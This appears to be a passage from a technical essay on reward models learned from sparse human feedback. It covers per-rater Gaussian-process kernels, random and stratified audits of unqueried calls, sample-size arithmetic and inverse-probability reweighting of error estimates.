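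Zhou and Biyik's neural reward models did badly on crowdsourced comparisons. The researchers also warn that their method might neglect the preferences of minorities, and they suggest replacing its single bell curve with a more flexible distribution.

Dropping the bell-curve assumption is unlikely to be enough, because the ensemble and the sampling method in the comparison don't make that assumption and also did badly. A distribution with several peaks still describes uncertainty about one reward function, and it will usually settle on a compromise as answers accumulate, so the model needs to account for who gave each answer.

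A GP can include this information by adding a second kernel that applies only to ratings from the same person:

$$k\big((x,i),(x',j)\big)=k_{\text{shared}}(x,x')+\delta_{ij}\,k_{\text{own}}(x,x')$$

Here $i$ and $j$ identify the raters, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if they are the same person and 0 otherwise. The first kernel captures what people agree on, and the second captures how each person departs from it. The 2011 trial had about 12 calls per person, which would allow a rough estimate of each person's standard.

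To find out whether this is necessary, a designer can have several people rate the same episodes and have each person rate a few of them twice. If people contradict themselves 5% of the time but contradict one another 30% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from their different standards.

### Auditing the calls that nobody was asked about

The most direct check is to ask some callers for feedback at random, even when the GP is confident. In the dialogue trial, each policy skipped feedback on about 700 calls, so auditing one in ten of those would have added about 70 questions to the 151 already asked. If the GP were wrong on 5% of the skipped calls, those 70 answers would have a 97% chance of exposing at least one error.

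Each audit answer also replaces the predicted label as the reward for that call, and the service can add it to the GP's data. The service should first record the GP's prediction, so that every audited call tests the model before helping to train it.

A designer should use the audit to calculate recall separately for failures and successes, because the GP's main weakness didn't show up in the overall error rate. The audit can also test calibration, although good calibration doesn't guarantee good recall.

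Zhang and colleagues build such a test into their system. They keep a quarter of the labelled images out of training and deploy an updated classifier only if its balanced accuracy on those images is above 0.92. The dialogue GP scored 0.76, so it would not have passed this test.

An audit based on ordinary callers' ratings measures only how well the GP predicts those ratings. If callers consistently overrate incomplete calls, the audit won't reveal the error. Finding such errors requires other evidence, such as a regular batch of test calls with known assignments. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly advises developers to look for examples with unusually high rewards but weak independent support, and to judge a trained policy by tests other than its own reward model.

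The number of questions the system asks can reveal a fault without extra work, as it did when the robot hand's thumb broke. After the first 50 calls, the dialogue service used an answer in about one call in eight, or roughly six in every block of 50. If that rate were steady, a block with 14 or more would occur by chance only about once in 400 blocks, so it would be a good reason to check for a fault. But a low query rate doesn't prove that the rewards are right, because the system doesn't ask when it is confident but wrong.

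### What an audit costs

Measuring the error rate precisely takes many answers. To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $E$ at 95% confidence, a random audit needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

Estimating an error rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 answers. The whole dialogue trial used 454 answers for learning, so an audit this precise would have roughly doubled the number of answers needed. If only 40% of callers replied, the service would have to ask 1,140 of them, and those who replied might not be typical.

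Recall is harder to measure because failures are rare. A sample of 456 skipped calls would contain about 44 failures, so a recall of 52% could be estimated only to within 15 points. Estimating it to within 5 points would take about 3,900 skipped calls, more than the trial had.

Checking whether the error rate is high takes far fewer answers from a person than measuring it precisely. If 59 randomly chosen calls contain no errors, the designer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%.

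The service can also audit more heavily where it expects failures. Suppose it has labelled 2,000 calls as successes, and 400 of them look suspicious because they were long or the caller repeated a request. The true error rate is 20% in this group and 1.25% among the other 1,600, which makes 5% overall. The service would do this most efficiently by auditing about 130 suspicious calls and 144 ordinary ones. It would get the same 2-point margin with 274 answers instead of 456, and should find about 28 errors instead of 23.

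The audited sample is deliberately unrepresentative, so the designer has to reweight it. Simply dividing 28 errors by 274 calls gives an error rate of 10%, twice the true one. The correct estimate gives each group its share of all the calls: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 5%. More generally, if the service audits call $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the estimated error rate over $N$ calls is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

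where $e_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A call with a 10% chance of an audit therefore stands for ten calls like it.

Every call must have some chance of an audit, including those the GP is most certain about. If the service never audits certain calls, reweighting cannot reveal their errors. Small groups of errors are also easy to miss. In the example, there is a 16% chance that the 144 ordinary calls contain no errors. If none are found, the designer should conclude that the error rate in that group could still be as high as 2%.

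The designer may not know in advance which calls are suspicious. *Using Error Decay Prediction to Overcome Practical Issues of Deep Active Learning* (2019) describes an earlier method that groups examples by similarity and samples more from any group where it has already found confident errors. For the restaurant service, finding one missed failure would lead to more audits of similar calls. The method is good at finding errors, but its changing sampling rates make the overall error rate harder to estimate. The simplest solution is to reserve part of the audit for calls chosen purely at random and use only those for the estimate.
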